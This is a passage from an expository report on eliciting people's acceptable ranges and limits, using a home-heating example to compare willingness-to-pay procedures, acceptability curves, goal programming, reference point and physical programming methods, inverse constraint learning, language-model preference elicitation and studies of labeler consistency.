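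*A de-biased direct question approach to measuring consumers' willingness to pay* (Hofstetter, Miller and colleagues, 2021) classifies this as a hypothetical method, because respondents usually don't have to buy anything. So Anna loses nothing by overstating her limits, or by understating them in the hope of a lower price.

Wang, Venkatesh and Chatterjee (2007), in *Reservation Price as a Range*, designed a procedure called ICERANGE that makes the answers count. "Incentive-compatible" means that a person does best by answering truthfully. The procedure works as follows:

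1. The researcher seals a price in an envelope and places it in front of the buyer, who can then see that the answers won't change the price.
2. The buyer names the highest price at which they would definitely buy. If the sealed price is at or below this level, they must buy at the sealed price.
3. The buyer names a price at which they are indifferent between buying and not buying. If the sealed price equals this one, they draw a ball from an urn with one green and one red ball, and buy only if it is green.
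4. The buyer names a price at which they have only a 10% chance of buying. If the sealed price equals this one, the urn has one green ball and nine red ones.
5. The researcher opens the envelope. If the price is between two of the buyer's answers, the chance of buying is also in between, in proportion to the distance.

For example, a buyer might be certain to buy at $3 and indifferent at $4. If the envelope contains $3.40, the chance of buying is 50 + 50 × (4 − 3.40)/(4 − 3) = 80%, so the urn has four green balls and one red. To estimate the price at which the buyer would certainly refuse, the researcher extends the line beyond the 10% answer.

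Wang and colleagues tested the procedure on a Belgian chocolate bar that none of the student participants had heard of, and on an Australian red wine. They compared it with two other binding methods. In the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, or BDM, a buyer names a single maximum price and must buy if the sealed price is no higher. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Three other groups answered non-binding questions about the chocolate. Everyone then got a real chance to buy at a special price, so the researchers could check their answers. The prediction error in the table is the average gap between a person's predicted chance of buying and what they did, counting a purchase as 1 and a refusal as 0.

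| Method | Average stated price, chocolate | Prediction error, chocolate | Prediction error, wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICERANGE | $2.97 (certain to buy), $3.48 (indifferent), $4.19 (certain to refuse) | 0.126 | 0.08 |
| BDM | $2.94 | 0.180 | 0.29 |
| Vickrey auction | $3.14 | 0.307 | 0.21 |
| Non-binding, would definitely buy | $2.02 | 0.315 | Not tested |
| Non-binding, indifferent | $2.71 | 0.337 | Not tested |
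| Non-binding, willing to pay | $2.39 | 0.339 | Not tested |

ICERANGE predicted purchases best in both studies. Its lead over BDM was only marginally significant for chocolate (p < 0.10) but clearer for wine (p < 0.01). The wine study had just 91 participants across three methods, all part-time MBA students. When Wang and colleagues turned each chocolate prediction into a yes or no, ICERANGE was wrong 11% of the time and BDM 18%, so ICERANGE's advantage didn't come only from being able to predict a chance between 0 and 1. Participants in the chocolate study found ICERANGE somewhat harder to understand, rating its clarity 3.85 out of 5, compared with 4.39 for BDM. The 10% question could probably be dropped, because prices calculated from the first two answers did almost as well.

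Of the 134 people who used ICERANGE for chocolate, 106 gave a range wider than 50 cents. Some of them may have named different prices only because they faced separate questions. Wang and colleagues' argument that truthful answers are always best is doubtful for a buyer with a definite value in mind. Someone who values the bar at exactly $4 gains by paying anything less, and would rather be certain of buying it at $3.40 than have an 80% chance of doing so. That buyer should answer $4 to every question. Buyers benefit from giving a range only if they would rather leave some decisions to a random draw.

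An ICERANGE interval contains the prices that a buyer accepts only some of the time, so it also differs from an acceptable range as defined here. A buyer who would definitely buy at $3 also accepts $2, although $2 is outside the interval. The interval measures how gradually acceptance turns into refusal, so it resembles an uncertainty interval for a single threshold. The chocolate results fit this interpretation, because students who were less sure of their tastes or of the product's quality tended to have wider intervals, though the correlations were modest (0.28 and 0.24). The wine study found no significant correlation.

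Dost and Wilken (2012), in *Measuring willingness to pay as a range, revisited*, developed a simpler range method with fewer restrictions and found that it performed about as well as ICERANGE. They also found that traditional questions about a single price reveal the midpoint of a person's range. In Wang and colleagues' study, however, the average BDM price for chocolate was within 3 cents of the bottom of the average range. This disagreement matters when converting existing single-price data into limits, because a price of $3 in that data could be one that a buyer would certainly pay or one that they would pay half the time. In simulations, Dost and Wilken found that single prices seldom identified the price that would bring in the most revenue, even when a seller needed only one price for everybody.

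### Acceptability curves

A researcher can ask people to rate a series of outcomes and find the limits from the ratings, instead of asking for the two limits directly. Park managers use this approach to decide how much crowding, noise or trail erosion to allow. It comes from the return potential model, which the social psychologist Jay Jackson published in 1965. Visitors might rate how acceptable it would be to meet 0, 5, 10 or 15 other groups on a trail in a day, often on a nine-point scale with a neutral middle. The researcher averages the ratings for each number of groups and plots the averages as a curve. The point where the curve crosses from acceptable to unacceptable can serve as the limit.

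If Ben rated temperatures from 15 to 27 °C, his curve would cross the neutral line once on the cold side and once on the hot side, with the acceptable range in between. Crowding surveys often look for only one crossing, on the assumption that each additional visitor makes the experience worse. National Parks Traveler's *Crowding In National Parks May Not Always Be Bad, Says Study* (2026) reports research that disputes this. Meeting other people in a park can create a powerful sense of something shared, which the researchers call "communitas". For visitors who value this, the curve could rise before it falls, and for some events the acceptable range might have a lower limit as well as an upper one.

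Averaging ratings can hide disagreement, just as pooling comparisons can. If Anna rates 17 °C at +3 and Ben rates it at −1, their average is +1, so 17 is acceptable on the curve even though Ben rejects it. Park researchers therefore also measure how closely people's ratings agree, which they call crystallization. *Norm Crystallization* (2009) recommends a measure by the political scientist Cees van der Eijk. The measure is 1 when everyone gives the same answer, 0 when answers are spread evenly across the scale, and −1 when half the answers are at each end.

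If the answers are spread evenly over S of the K points on a scale, agreement is

A = U × (1 − (S − 1)/(K − 1))

where U is 1 if the chosen points are next to each other and falls as the gaps between them grow. Answers split evenly between two neighboring points on a five-point scale give A = 1 × (1 − 1/4) = 0.75. Real answers are rarely so even, so the method divides them into layers that are, then averages the results according to the number of answers in each layer. Suppose 90% of visitors choose the top of a five-point scale and 10% choose the bottom. One layer contains the 10% at the bottom and an equal number at the top, and scores −1. The remaining 80% all gave the same answer and score 1. The overall agreement is 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.6.

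The paper applies this measure to 1,151 survey questions from 18 US national parks and finds an average agreement of 0.53. It concludes that agreement is generally high, but in questions that covered a series of conditions from low to high impact, agreement averaged 0.63 for the first third, 0.41 for the middle third and 0.48 for the last. People agree that an almost empty trail is fine, but they agree less about conditions in the middle, where the limit is often likely to be. They also agreed more about which conditions they preferred than about which were minimally acceptable, so the lower figures are more relevant to anyone collecting limits.

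How the questions were presented made a larger difference. People agreed considerably more when questions used pictures or sound recordings than when they used words or numbers, perhaps because everyone was judging the same thing. Visitors who read "fifteen groups a day" each have to imagine how crowded the trail would look.

The measure describes agreement about each condition separately, not about the range as a whole. To compare ranges, a researcher would have to find the crossing points on each person's curve and see how much they differ between people. Rating every condition takes longer than naming two limits, but the additional answers can reveal features that the limits don't show.

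### Gaps, gradual edges and careless answers

An acceptable range can have a gap. Suppose Anna can receive a parcel from 7 to 9 in the morning or from 5 to 8 in the evening. If a courier asks for her earliest and latest acceptable times, she will say 7 a.m. and 8 p.m., and the parcel may arrive at noon. Ellerby and colleagues found a similar problem when they asked what would happen if a 10% recycling rate increased by 50%. The phrase could mean a rise to 15% or to 60%. Most participants didn't report the ambiguity, but a few drew an interval from 15 to 60, which includes 30, a value neither reading allows. Asking afterwards whether the person would reject anything between the two limits would find most gaps. A curve of one person's ratings would also show them if the researcher included values inside the gap.

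The edges of a range can also be gradual. Ben may be fully comfortable from 20 to 22 °C, refuse anything below 18.5 or above 24, and become steadily less happy in between. Describing this takes four limits, two where he stops being fully comfortable and two where he refuses, much like Van Westendorp's questions about prices. If acceptance changes linearly between these limits, 19.25 °C is halfway between comfort and refusal. "Halfway" still has to be defined, because it could mean that Ben refuses 19.25 °C on half of all evenings or that he puts up with it every evening with mild discomfort, and a controller might treat those two cases very differently.

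Group data can also slope gradually when each person's range has sharp edges, as with the building whose occupants have different minimums. Ellerby and colleagues plotted how many participants included each value in their intervals, and differences between participants could be enough to make the sides of that plot slope. Developers would need each person's own answers to tell whether a slope reflects disagreement between people or discomfort that grows gradually for each person.

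A respondent may also give a wide range to save effort. Survey researchers call this satisficing as well, though the person is settling for an easy answer, not an acceptable outcome. A labeler who earns a fixed amount per question could mark nearly the whole scale each time and finish early. Such answers would do harm if a system were trained to treat the range as permission, because it would learn that almost anything is acceptable. Careless respondents can also give ranges that are too narrow. When Ellerby and colleagues asked about invented words, some participants marked only the center of the scale, probably out of habit from ordinary surveys.

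A wide range can come from a careless respondent or from someone who really is easy to please. Asking separately about a value near the edge of the range helps tell them apart. If Ben says he accepts 12 to 30 °C, the controller can ask whether he would be happy to spend the evening at 13 °C. Van Westendorp's questions provide another check, since the four prices should rise from "too cheap" to "too expensive", and a person who answers at random will often get the order wrong. ICERANGE discourages carelessness, because a buyer who claims to accept a high price may have to pay it.

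## Constraints: limits on several outcomes at once

Ben's constraints on the heating are a temperature of 20 to 22 °C and a cost of at most €120 a month, or about €4 a day. His acceptable set contains every combination of temperature and cost that satisfies both. He gave the limits separately, so the set is a rectangle in which any temperature from 20 to 22 °C is acceptable at any cost up to €4 a day.

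Suppose heating the house costs 25 cents a day for each degree it is kept warmer than the air outside. When it is 8 °C outside, keeping the house at 20 °C costs €3, which meets both of Ben's limits. When it is 0 °C outside, 20 °C costs €5, and his €4 limit allows only 16 °C. Each limit sounds reasonable, but no setting meets both that day.

At 4 °C outside, the only setting that qualifies is 20 °C for €4. This corner of the rectangle combines the coldest room Ben accepts with the highest price he accepts, and he may well reject it. He was probably picturing a modest bill when he named 20 °C and a comfortable room when he named €4. His real acceptable set might be the rectangle with that corner cut off. For example, he might want at least one degree above 20 for every euro he pays above €3. Neither of the original questions could have revealed this constraint, because it applies to both quantities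 together. The real set can also extend beyond the rectangle, since he might accept 19 °C for a smaller bill.

Asking Ben whether he would accept the corner can show the controller that some of it must be excluded, but not how much. The number of checks also grows quickly, because ten quantities form 45 pairs. If every constraint is a straight-line limit like these, the acceptable set is convex, which means that any mixture of two acceptable outcomes is also acceptable. Some designs for AI systems with aspirations rely on this property.

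### Goal programming

Decision analysts have worked on conflicting targets since the 1950s. González-Pachón traces goal programming to a 1955 paper by Abraham Charnes, William Cooper and Robert Ferguson, who wanted a formula for executive pay in a division of a large company. Ordinary regression couldn't handle the conditions they placed on the formula, so they minimized the sum of its absolute deviations instead.

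In goal programming, a person sets a target for each outcome, along with either weights or an order of priority. Software then finds the option that misses the targets by the smallest weighted total. On the day when it is 0 °C outside, the targets might be at least 20 °C and at most €4, with each degree of heating costing 25 cents. If one euro over budget counts as much as one degree too cold, 16 °C scores 4 because it is four degrees short, and 20 °C scores 1 because it is €1 over. The program picks 20 °C, and would switch to 16 °C only if a euro counted for more than four degrees. It never picks a temperature in between, because every degree costs the same.

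When goals have priorities, the software handles them strictly in order. If Ben puts temperature first, he gets 20 °C however much it costs. A farmer might put an income of at least $10,000 first, 20 hours of leisure a week second, and an income of at least $12,000 third. The same quantity can appear twice, so people can separate what they need from what they would like.

To revise the result, the person changes a target, a weight or a priority and runs the program again. Setting the weights requires deciding how many degrees a euro is worth, which limits seemed to make unnecessary. A target can also be a range, as in goal interval programming, a variant that Charnes and Cooper (1975) mention in *Goal Programming and Multiple Objective Optimizations*.

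### The reference point method

On the day when it is 8 °C outside, every setting from 20 to 22 °C meets both of Ben's targets. Each scores zero, so the score doesn't favor the cheapest. Wierzbicki (1998), in *Reference Point Methods in Vector Optimization and Decision Support*, treats this as the basic defect of goal programming, which can return one option when another is better in every respect. He compares goal programming software to a manager's staff who stop work once they reach their targets, whereas a perfect staff would keep looking for improvements.

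In his method, the person gives two levels for each outcome. The aspiration level would be good to reach, and the reservation level should be reached if at all possible. This reservation level is a planning target, unlike the walk-away point in a negotiation. Between the two levels, the software scores each outcome by

s = (value − reservation) / (aspiration − reservation)

so that s is 0 at the reservation level and 1 at the aspiration level. It then chooses the option with the highest overall score,

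S = (smallest s + ε × sum of all s) / (1 + kε)

where k is the number of outcomes and ε is a small positive number. The smallest s dominates, so a very low bill can't make up for a freezing room. The term with ε breaks ties in favor of options that do better on the other outcomes.

Suppose Ben's aspiration levels are 20 °C and €4, and his reservation levels are 16 °C and €5. When it is 0 °C outside, the method picks 18 °C, which costs €4.50. Both outcomes are halfway between their two levels, so S = 0.5. The temperature would score only 0.25 at 17 °C, and the cost would score only 0.25 at 19 °C.

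The overall score also shows whether the limits are compatible. If even the best option has a negative score, no option meets all the reservation levels. That happens when it is −8 °C outside, because heating to 16 °C then costs €6.

Ben can look at 18 °C for €4.50, change his levels and try again. Wierzbicki expects people to change their minds as they go and regards their inconsistency as valuable for learning. Ben never has to state a weight, but the levels he sets in degrees and euros still imply a trade-off. His levels are four degrees apart for temperature and €1 apart for cost, so the method treats four degrees and €1 as equally important. Wierzbicki gives formulas for converting weights into aspiration levels and back.

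According to *On goal programming formulations*, continuing to improve outcomes past their targets lets people move the targets freely, because the result is always efficient, meaning that no outcome can improve without another getting worse. It also abandons part of Simon's idea of satisficing, and Wierzbicki calls it "quasi-satisficing". A developer who wants a system to stop once the outcome is good enough would therefore prefer goal programming, which stops at the target even when further improvement is possible without making any outcome worse.

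Wierzbicki also separates hard constraints, which a solution can never violate, from soft constraints, which express wishes and are better treated as extra objectives with aspiration levels. In his example, a computer model of a gear transmission could not meet aspiration levels that the user set arbitrarily. Levels based on mechanical experience were nearly attainable, and relaxing the soft constraints then improved both objectives under study. People without such experience may set impossible limits at first, so they need to see what is attainable before their answers are very useful.

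### Physical programming

The engineer Achille Messac developed physical programming to spare designers from repeatedly adjusting weights. The designer divides each measure into bands: highly desirable, desirable, tolerable, undesirable, highly undesirable and unacceptable. Ben might set the boundaries for his daily heating bill at €2, €3, €4, €5 and €6.

Kovach, Cho and Antony (2006), in *Development of an experiment-based robust design paradigm for multiple quality characteristics*, apply the method to product quality. They divide soft measures into bands and treat hard measures, which are either acceptable or not, as ordinary constraints. A soft measure that should be as small or as large as possible has six bands. One with a desired range in the middle, such as Ben's temperature, has eleven, so Ben would have to name ten boundaries.

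The software converts each set of bands into a penalty that is zero at the ideal value and rises more steeply in worse bands. It then looks for the option with the lowest total penalty. The steepness follows a "one versus others" rule, under which moving one measure from undesirable to tolerable takes priority over moving all the others from tolerable to desirable. Suppose Ben also cares about noise, which makes three measures, and crossing the tolerable band adds 1 point to the penalty. Crossing the undesirable band must then add more than 2 points, because moving the other two measures from tolerable to desirable can remove 2. The software calculates the weights from these rules and the widths of the bands. If the designer dislikes the result, the natural revision is to move a boundary.

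The method assumes that a rating such as "undesirable" is equally serious on every measure. If Ben calls 19 °C undesirable because he would need a sweater, and €5 undesirable because he would have to skip other bills, the program treats the two as equally bad. Designers can base their bands on records and experience, as Kovach and colleagues suggest, but a household user asked for ten temperature boundaries would probably invent some of them.

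### Experiments with users

Afsar, Silvennoinen and colleagues (2024), in *An experimental design for comparing interactive methods based on their desirable properties*, tested the reference point method on students at the University of Málaga. The 164 participants looked for a good balance between social, economic and environmental objectives. Each used one of three methods:

- In the reference point method, they named an aspiration level for each objective and received four solutions.
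- In NIMBUS, they looked at a current solution and said which objectives should improve, which were fine, and which could get worse, if necessary down to a stated limit.
- In E-NAUTILUS, they started from a poor solution and chose among options that improved every objective at once.

The ratings in the table are averages on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Result | Reference point | NIMBUS | E-NAUTILUS |
|---|---|---|---|
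| First solutions reflected my preferences | 4.05 | 5.34 | 4.97 |
| Satisfied with the solution I chose | 4.81 | 5.68 | 5.14 |
| Had to work hard | 4.60 | 4.27 | 3.84 |
| Felt tired | 4.25 | 4.34 | 2.95 |
| Stopped because of failure or other problems | 16 of 56 | 4 of 44 | 6 of 64 |

Afsar and colleagues suggest that a reference point is simple to state, but that participants struggled to decide which one would lead to a good solution. NIMBUS users also set levels and limits, but while looking at an available solution. This suggests that developers should ask for limits alongside a concrete case. NIMBUS users had difficulties too, and 43% of them restarted at least once, compared with 18% for the reference point method. The participants were students with little at stake.

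Nobody in this experiment set weights or answered direct questions about trade-offs, so it gives no evidence that limits work better than either method. In an older experiment, management students designed a plan for sampling and inspecting goods, using both an interactive procedure and a method where they stated their preferences in advance. They preferred the solutions from the interactive procedure and found it easier to use, but they learned more about the structure of the problem from the other method.

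### Constraints inferred from behavior

A system can also try to infer a person's limits from their behavior. In inverse constraint learning, the system starts with a description of the available actions and the person's goal, then looks for restrictions that would explain why the person didn't pursue that goal more directly. Dexter Scobee and Shankar Sastry published an influential version in 2020 and tested it on simulated behavior and on recordings of people walking around an obstacle.

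Their approach assumes that people usually choose better options but sometimes choose worse ones. Suppose the controller models Ben as wanting only to save money, with each extra degree halving the odds of his choosing a setting. For settings of 18, 19, 20, 21, 22 and 23 °C, the odds are then 32 : 16 : 8 : 4 : 2 : 1. If Ben had no limits, he would choose 18 or 19 °C on about 76% of evenings, and the chance of his choosing 20 °C or more on ten evenings in a row would be about one in 1.7 million.

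The learner compares possible constraints by how much they improve the fit. If a constraint forbids options with a total probability of p, and none of the N observed choices is among them, the probability of the observed behavior rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − p))^N

Forbidding everything below 20 °C multiplies the likelihood of Ben's choices by 1.7 million, so the learner adds that constraint. It then keeps adding constraints until the next one would improve the fit too little. Without this stopping rule, the learner would eventually forbid everything Ben hadn't done, because forbidding any option he never chose improves the fit at least slightly.

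An action that nobody took may be forbidden or merely unattractive, and a learner can't easily tell which. Suppose Ben also never chose 23 °C, which is outside his range but is also the most expensive setting. Once the learner has ruled out temperatures below 20 °C, the chance that Ben would choose 23 °C on a given evening is only 1 in 15 even if he finds it acceptable, so there is a 50% chance that he would avoid it for ten evenings simply to save money. The learner can therefore infer limits that stop people from doing something tempting, but it learns little about limits they have no reason to approach.

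The cold limit is less certain than it appears, because the controller's calculation was based on the assumption that Ben cares only about money. He could have made the same ten choices without any limit if he strongly liked warmth, or his landlord might have locked the thermostat at 20 °C. Watching him under different conditions would help. If he turns the heating down to 19 °C when energy prices double, 20 °C was a preference he was willing to give up to save money. If he stays at 20 °C, a firm limit is more likely, although a very strong preference would look the same.

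Mistakes cause a different problem. A hard constraint gives forbidden actions zero probability, so if Ben once forgot to turn the heating up and the room stayed at 19 °C for an evening, that single evening would rule out a 20 °C minimum.

### Constraints drawn out in conversation

If behavior can't show whether 23 °C is unacceptable or just expensive, the controller can ask Ben. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model can choose such questions well. In its approach, generative active task elicitation (GATE), the model reads the conversation so far and writes the question it predicts will be most informative. Depending on the version, the model writes example cases for the user to judge, yes-or-no questions, or open-ended questions.

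The experiments had 388 participants and three tasks: which articles a person would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of text look like valid email addresses. Participants spent up to five minutes either answering questions from GPT-4, the model used in the main experiments, or describing their views in writing. In the article task, two other groups labeled real examples instead. Everyone then judged new cases, either 16 articles, 28 situations involving bread or 54 email addresses. GPT-4 predicted these judgments from each person's earlier answers.

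Li and colleagues measured the probability that the model gave to each person's actual judgment, and gave more credit to methods that improved the predictions quickly. On this measure, open-ended questions did better than written descriptions for articles and email addresses, and better than labeled examples for articles. For the bread situations, the questions did about as well as written descriptions. Participants generally found the conversations less mentally demanding than writing a description, and the model's questions didn't noticeably shift their judgments.

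GATE's advantage came partly from speed. When Li and colleagues compared only the predictions made after the full five minutes, GATE usually still did better, but the difference was not always statistically significant. Predictions improved early and then leveled off, so a much longer conversation might not have helped.

The bread and email tasks are close to the problem of finding an acceptable set, because participants gave yes-or-no verdicts on whether each case was permissible or valid. Labelers in the training method Safe RLHF similarly mark answers as safe or unsafe. Participants didn't name numerical limits, so the study supports using conversation to find which considerations matter to a person, but doesn't show that a model can locate Ben's minimum to within a degree.

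### Limits that nobody listed

Even a patient interviewer will miss some of the outcomes a person cares about. Ben mentions temperature and cost, but he doesn't think to mention damp, noise at night or frozen pipes. A controller that saves money by leaving the spare room unheated could satisfy every limit he gave while mold grows on the wall. The problem is worse for a general-purpose assistant, which can affect far more things than anyone could list. Omissions also matter more as the system gets better at searching, because a stronger search is more likely to find an option that does very well on the listed measures and very badly on an unlisted one.

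The usual reply is that people can add limits as cases arise, and seeing concrete results does help people notice things they had not considered. In the experiment by Afsar and colleagues, 99 of the 164 participants said that some solutions surprised them, often because improving one objective had made another worse. Participants in the study by Li and colleagues also said the questions made them think of things they had not anticipated. A controller could use inverse constraint learning to propose limits, such as a maximum of 22 °C, and ask Ben whether they are right.

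Constraints are well suited to fixing omissions, because adding a limit while keeping the old ones can only remove outcomes from the acceptable set. Adding a humidity limit, for example, can't make a previously forbidden temperature acceptable. Adding new comparisons to a reward model doesn't give this guarantee, since refitting the model can change the scores of outcomes unrelated to the new data.

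Adding more limits can eventually leave no acceptable option, so the controller needs a rule for that case. It could follow an order of priority, as in goal programming, or relax the soft limits while keeping the hard ones. It could also show Ben what he would have to give up, which is more useful to him than a message that his limits conflict. On the day when it is 0 °C outside, he can keep 20 °C by paying €1 more or stay within his budget by accepting 16 °C.

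The reply works when people see the damage early and can undo it. Ben can wipe off a little mold and add a limit on humidity. But carbon monoxide could poison him before he adds a limit on it, and he may never notice harm to his neighbors, so designers need to set some limits in advance and restrict how far a system can change quantities that nobody has mentioned. Wierzbicki's method already allows for outcomes that should stay near a reference level, so a controller could keep humidity close to its usual value until Ben permits a change. This works only for quantities the controller can measure, and somebody still has to decide which sensors to install.

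## How consistently people answer each kind of question

A controller can respect Ben's limits only if his answers are dependable. Reliability, which is separate from accuracy, covers how closely his answers match other people's and how much they change from month to month. If Ben says 20 °C is the lowest temperature he accepts, researchers could check the accuracy of that answer by lowering the room to 19 °C and seeing whether he objects.

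Most studies of labeling report only how much people agree with each other. Agreement doesn't measure whether each person answers consistently or whether the answers are correct. A person can give the same answer every time and still disagree with others, and a whole panel can agree on the age of someone in a photograph and be wrong by ten years.

### The same experts, asked both ways

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, tested comparisons and ratings on the same material. They recruited 15 specialists in Chinese painting to judge 150 works, 50 each of flowers and birds, landscapes, and figures. Five specialists covered each category, judging every painting's brushwork, color, composition, artistic conception and overall quality.

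The experts scored each painting from 1 to 5 on all five qualities, which produced 3,750 ratings. After a two-day break, they saw the paintings in pairs and chose the better one for each quality, or called a tie. The researchers used 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in each category of 50 paintings, which produced 45,900 comparisons.

To measure agreement, they turned each expert's answers into a ranking and calculated Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and close to 0 when they show no overall agreement. They also repeatedly split each panel into two groups and correlated the groups' rankings.

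| Measure | Comparisons | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among experts (Kendall's W) | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Correlation between two halves of a panel | 0.836 | 0.757 |
| Correlation of one expert's ranking with the whole panel's | 0.860 | 0.791 |
| Pairs on which all five experts gave the same result | 42.4% | 28.7% |
| Total working time | About 108 hours | About 7 hours |

Comparisons scored higher than ratings on every measure of agreement, but the experts also put far more work into them. Each expert rated a painting once per quality and compared it with others about 24 times, so an occasional slip had less effect on the ranking from comparisons. The figures for single pairs are a fairer test. For these, Zhao and colleagues converted the ratings into comparisons, so a painting rated 4 beat one rated 3. Comparisons still scored higher, although a five-point scale puts ratings at a disadvantage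 by turning many small differences into ties.

In the time five experts spent comparing the paintings, more than 70 could have rated them. An average of 70 ratings would be much more stable than an average of five, so comparisons are not clearly the better use of a fixed budget. They make more sense when qualified people are scarce. Fewer comparisons might also have been enough, since the rankings settled well before 612 pairs when an AI model judged the paintings in place of the experts.

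The experts did the comparisons later, when they already knew the paintings, which may have helped. Before and during the rating phase, they could look at sample paintings for each score, an aid that raters in most projects don't have. Even so, they used the scale very differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10% to 81% across experts.

The researchers checked consistency by showing each expert 30 pairs a second time. Individual experts gave the same answer 78% to 93% of the time. Few judgments were circular, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. These figures cover only comparisons, so they don't show whether the experts compared more consistently than they rated.

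Accuracy is harder to check because paintings have no true score. The nearest substitute was a set of high, medium and low tiers that the experts had agreed on through discussion. For sets of three paintings, one from each tier, the order from comparisons matched the tiers 92% of the time and the order from ratings 86%. Since experts also chose the tiers, these figures are partly another measure of agreement.

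A smaller study supports this. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to judge how well captions matched images. On average, comparisons were faster than ratings and produced more agreement. A single comparison can therefore be quick even when a full set takes a long time.

People often disagree when they compare AI answers. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that the two experts who judged each pair of answers disagreed on 50.1% of the 10,461 comparisons in its dataset. The InstructGPT labelers disagreed much less often.

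### How a few ratings fixed the scale

Like the comparisons used to train a reward model, the painting comparisons gave no fixed scale. To set one, Zhao and colleagues fixed the scores of the paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on most. For each category and quality, they picked up to two paintings at each of the scores 2, 3 and 4, for a total of three to six out of 50.

They then calculated Elo scores from the comparisons. A painting's score rises when it wins and falls when it loses, and it moves further when the result is surprising. After each pass through the data, the fixed paintings move part of the way back to the level that their ratings imply:

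new score = old score + 0.15 × (target − old score)

If a fixed painting has a target of 1,900 and its score has drifted to 2,000, it moves back to 1,985. The other paintings are then scored against it in the next pass. At the end, a curve converts each Elo score q to the experts' scale:

rating = 1 + 4 / (1 + e^(−(aq + b)))

The researchers chose a and b so that the curve matched the fixed paintings' average ratings as closely as possible.

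The researchers repeated the analysis with a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties, to see how much the fixed paintings mattered. Without fixed paintings, the two methods ranked the paintings almost identically, with a correlation of 0.999, but their scores differed by an average of 0.28 points on the five-point scale. With fixed paintings, the average difference fell to 0.16. The ratings had little effect on the order but made the scores more comparable.

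A score of 3 on this scale means that a painting is middling, but it doesn't show whether a museum would hang it. With very little extra work, the experts could set a rough threshold on the scale by also saying which of the fixed paintings they would hang.

### Placing an item among shared examples

Goldilocks is a labeling tool that collects a range instead of a single rating. Chen, Weld and Zhang (2021), in *Goldilocks*, designed it for crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. Suppose a worker has to judge how filling a plate of pasta is:

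1. The worker sees a scale with short descriptions and about seven foods that other people have already placed on it.
2. The worker moves a lower marker up from the bottom and stops at the first food that isn't clearly less filling than the pasta.
3. The worker moves an upper marker down from the top and stops at the first food that isn't clearly more filling.
4. The pasta joins the scale as another example for the worker's later judgments.

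If a salad is at 0.3, a sandwich at 0.5, a curry at 0.6 and a large burger at 0.8 on a scale of how filling meals are, a worker who can't tell whether a pasta dish is more or less filling than the sandwich or the curry will give it a range of 0.5 to 0.6. This range shows how precisely the worker can place the pasta, not how filling a meal should be, so it is closer to an uncertainty interval than to an acceptable range.

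The first experiment tested only the shared examples. Workers gave single values using either a written scale or seven examples. Ten workers judged each item in each version. The table shows their average disagreement, measured as a standard error on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What workers judged | Written scale | Shared examples | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| How toxic an online comment is | 0.073 | 0.064 | 13% lower |
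| How filling a food is | 0.064 | 0.055 | 13% lower |
| How old a person in a photo is | 0.028 | 0.044 | 61% higher |

Examples made answers more consistent for toxicity and food, where people have no common scale, but less consistent for age. With ten workers per item, the age figures correspond to a typical spread of about five years on the written scale and eight years with examples. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because everyone already understands years, while a photograph of an older person indicates age imprecisely. The full version of Goldilocks therefore shows both examples and written labels.

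Degrees and euros are also familiar units, so Ben may not need examples to understand the scale. He may still need them to know what he is judging, such as what an evening at 19 °C feels like. Examples can also raise agreement by pulling everyone toward the same answer. This experiment measured how much workers disagreed with each other, not how far their estimates were from the true ages.

The second experiment tested how consistently workers placed the same item. Each worker placed 20 items, with the first item repeated as the 10th and 20th. Only some workers could see where they had placed other items earlier, and seeing this made no significant difference to consistency for toxicity, food or age. Among the workers who had moved the repeated item furthest the first time, seeing earlier placements seemed to help with toxicity and food, but these groups had only 12 to 15 sessions each, too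 few to be sure.

The second experiment also gives a rough idea of how much of the disagreement between workers came from inconsistency in each worker's own answers. On average, workers moved the repeated comment or food by 0.11 to 0.14 of the scale the first time it returned and by 0.05 to 0.09 the second time. Two different workers from the first experiment would typically have placed the same item about 0.2 apart. Workers therefore disagreed with one another more than with their own earlier answers, although they saw the repeated item within one session and may have remembered where they had put it.

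The third experiment tested the ranges on comments and food. Separate workers compared every pair of items directly and could say that two items were indistinguishable. Chen and colleagues then tried to predict the proportions of these answers from ranges and from single ratings. They counted two items as indistinguishable if the same worker's ranges for them overlapped. The predictions from ranges were slightly closer to the direct comparisons than those from single ratings, with 9% lower error for comments and 6% lower error for food.

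Ranges had a clearer advantage over the common practice of treating disagreement between workers as a sign that an item is ambiguous. That practice wrongly merged 44% of the comment pairs and 68% of the food pairs that people could tell apart, compared with 22% and 31% for ranges.

The width of the ranges had almost no relation to how much other workers disagreed when they gave single ratings (R² below 0.01), so an item that one person found hard to place was not especially likely to divide a group. Chen (2023) builds on this difference in *Understanding and Addressing Uncertainty of the Crowd*, using "ambiguity" for each person's uncertainty and "disagreement" for the uncertainty that appears only when several people's judgments are combined. His later system gives workers more context for ambiguous items and sends disputed items to a discussion. More context could help Ben if he doesn't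 know whether he minds 19 °C. A discussion with Anna may not change either of their limits, and doesn't need to.

Ranges take longer to collect than single ratings. The table gives the median time for a worker to judge ten items, in minutes.

| Format | Food | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Single ratings on a written scale | 5.1 | 4.0 |
| Goldilocks ranges | 7.2 | 9.9 |
| All 45 comparisons | 8.6 | 8.4 |

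Chen and colleagues calculate that Goldilocks costs 20% to 48% less than collecting ratings and comparisons separately. That calculation is fair for a project that needs both, but a project that needs only ratings would pay 1.4 to 2.5 times as much to collect ranges instead.

Larger collections don't need every possible comparison. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2023) found that the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to N log N, where N is the number of items. Going from 100 to 200 items takes about 2.3 times as many comparisons, while the number of possible pairs quadruples.

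### Choosing every answer that might fit

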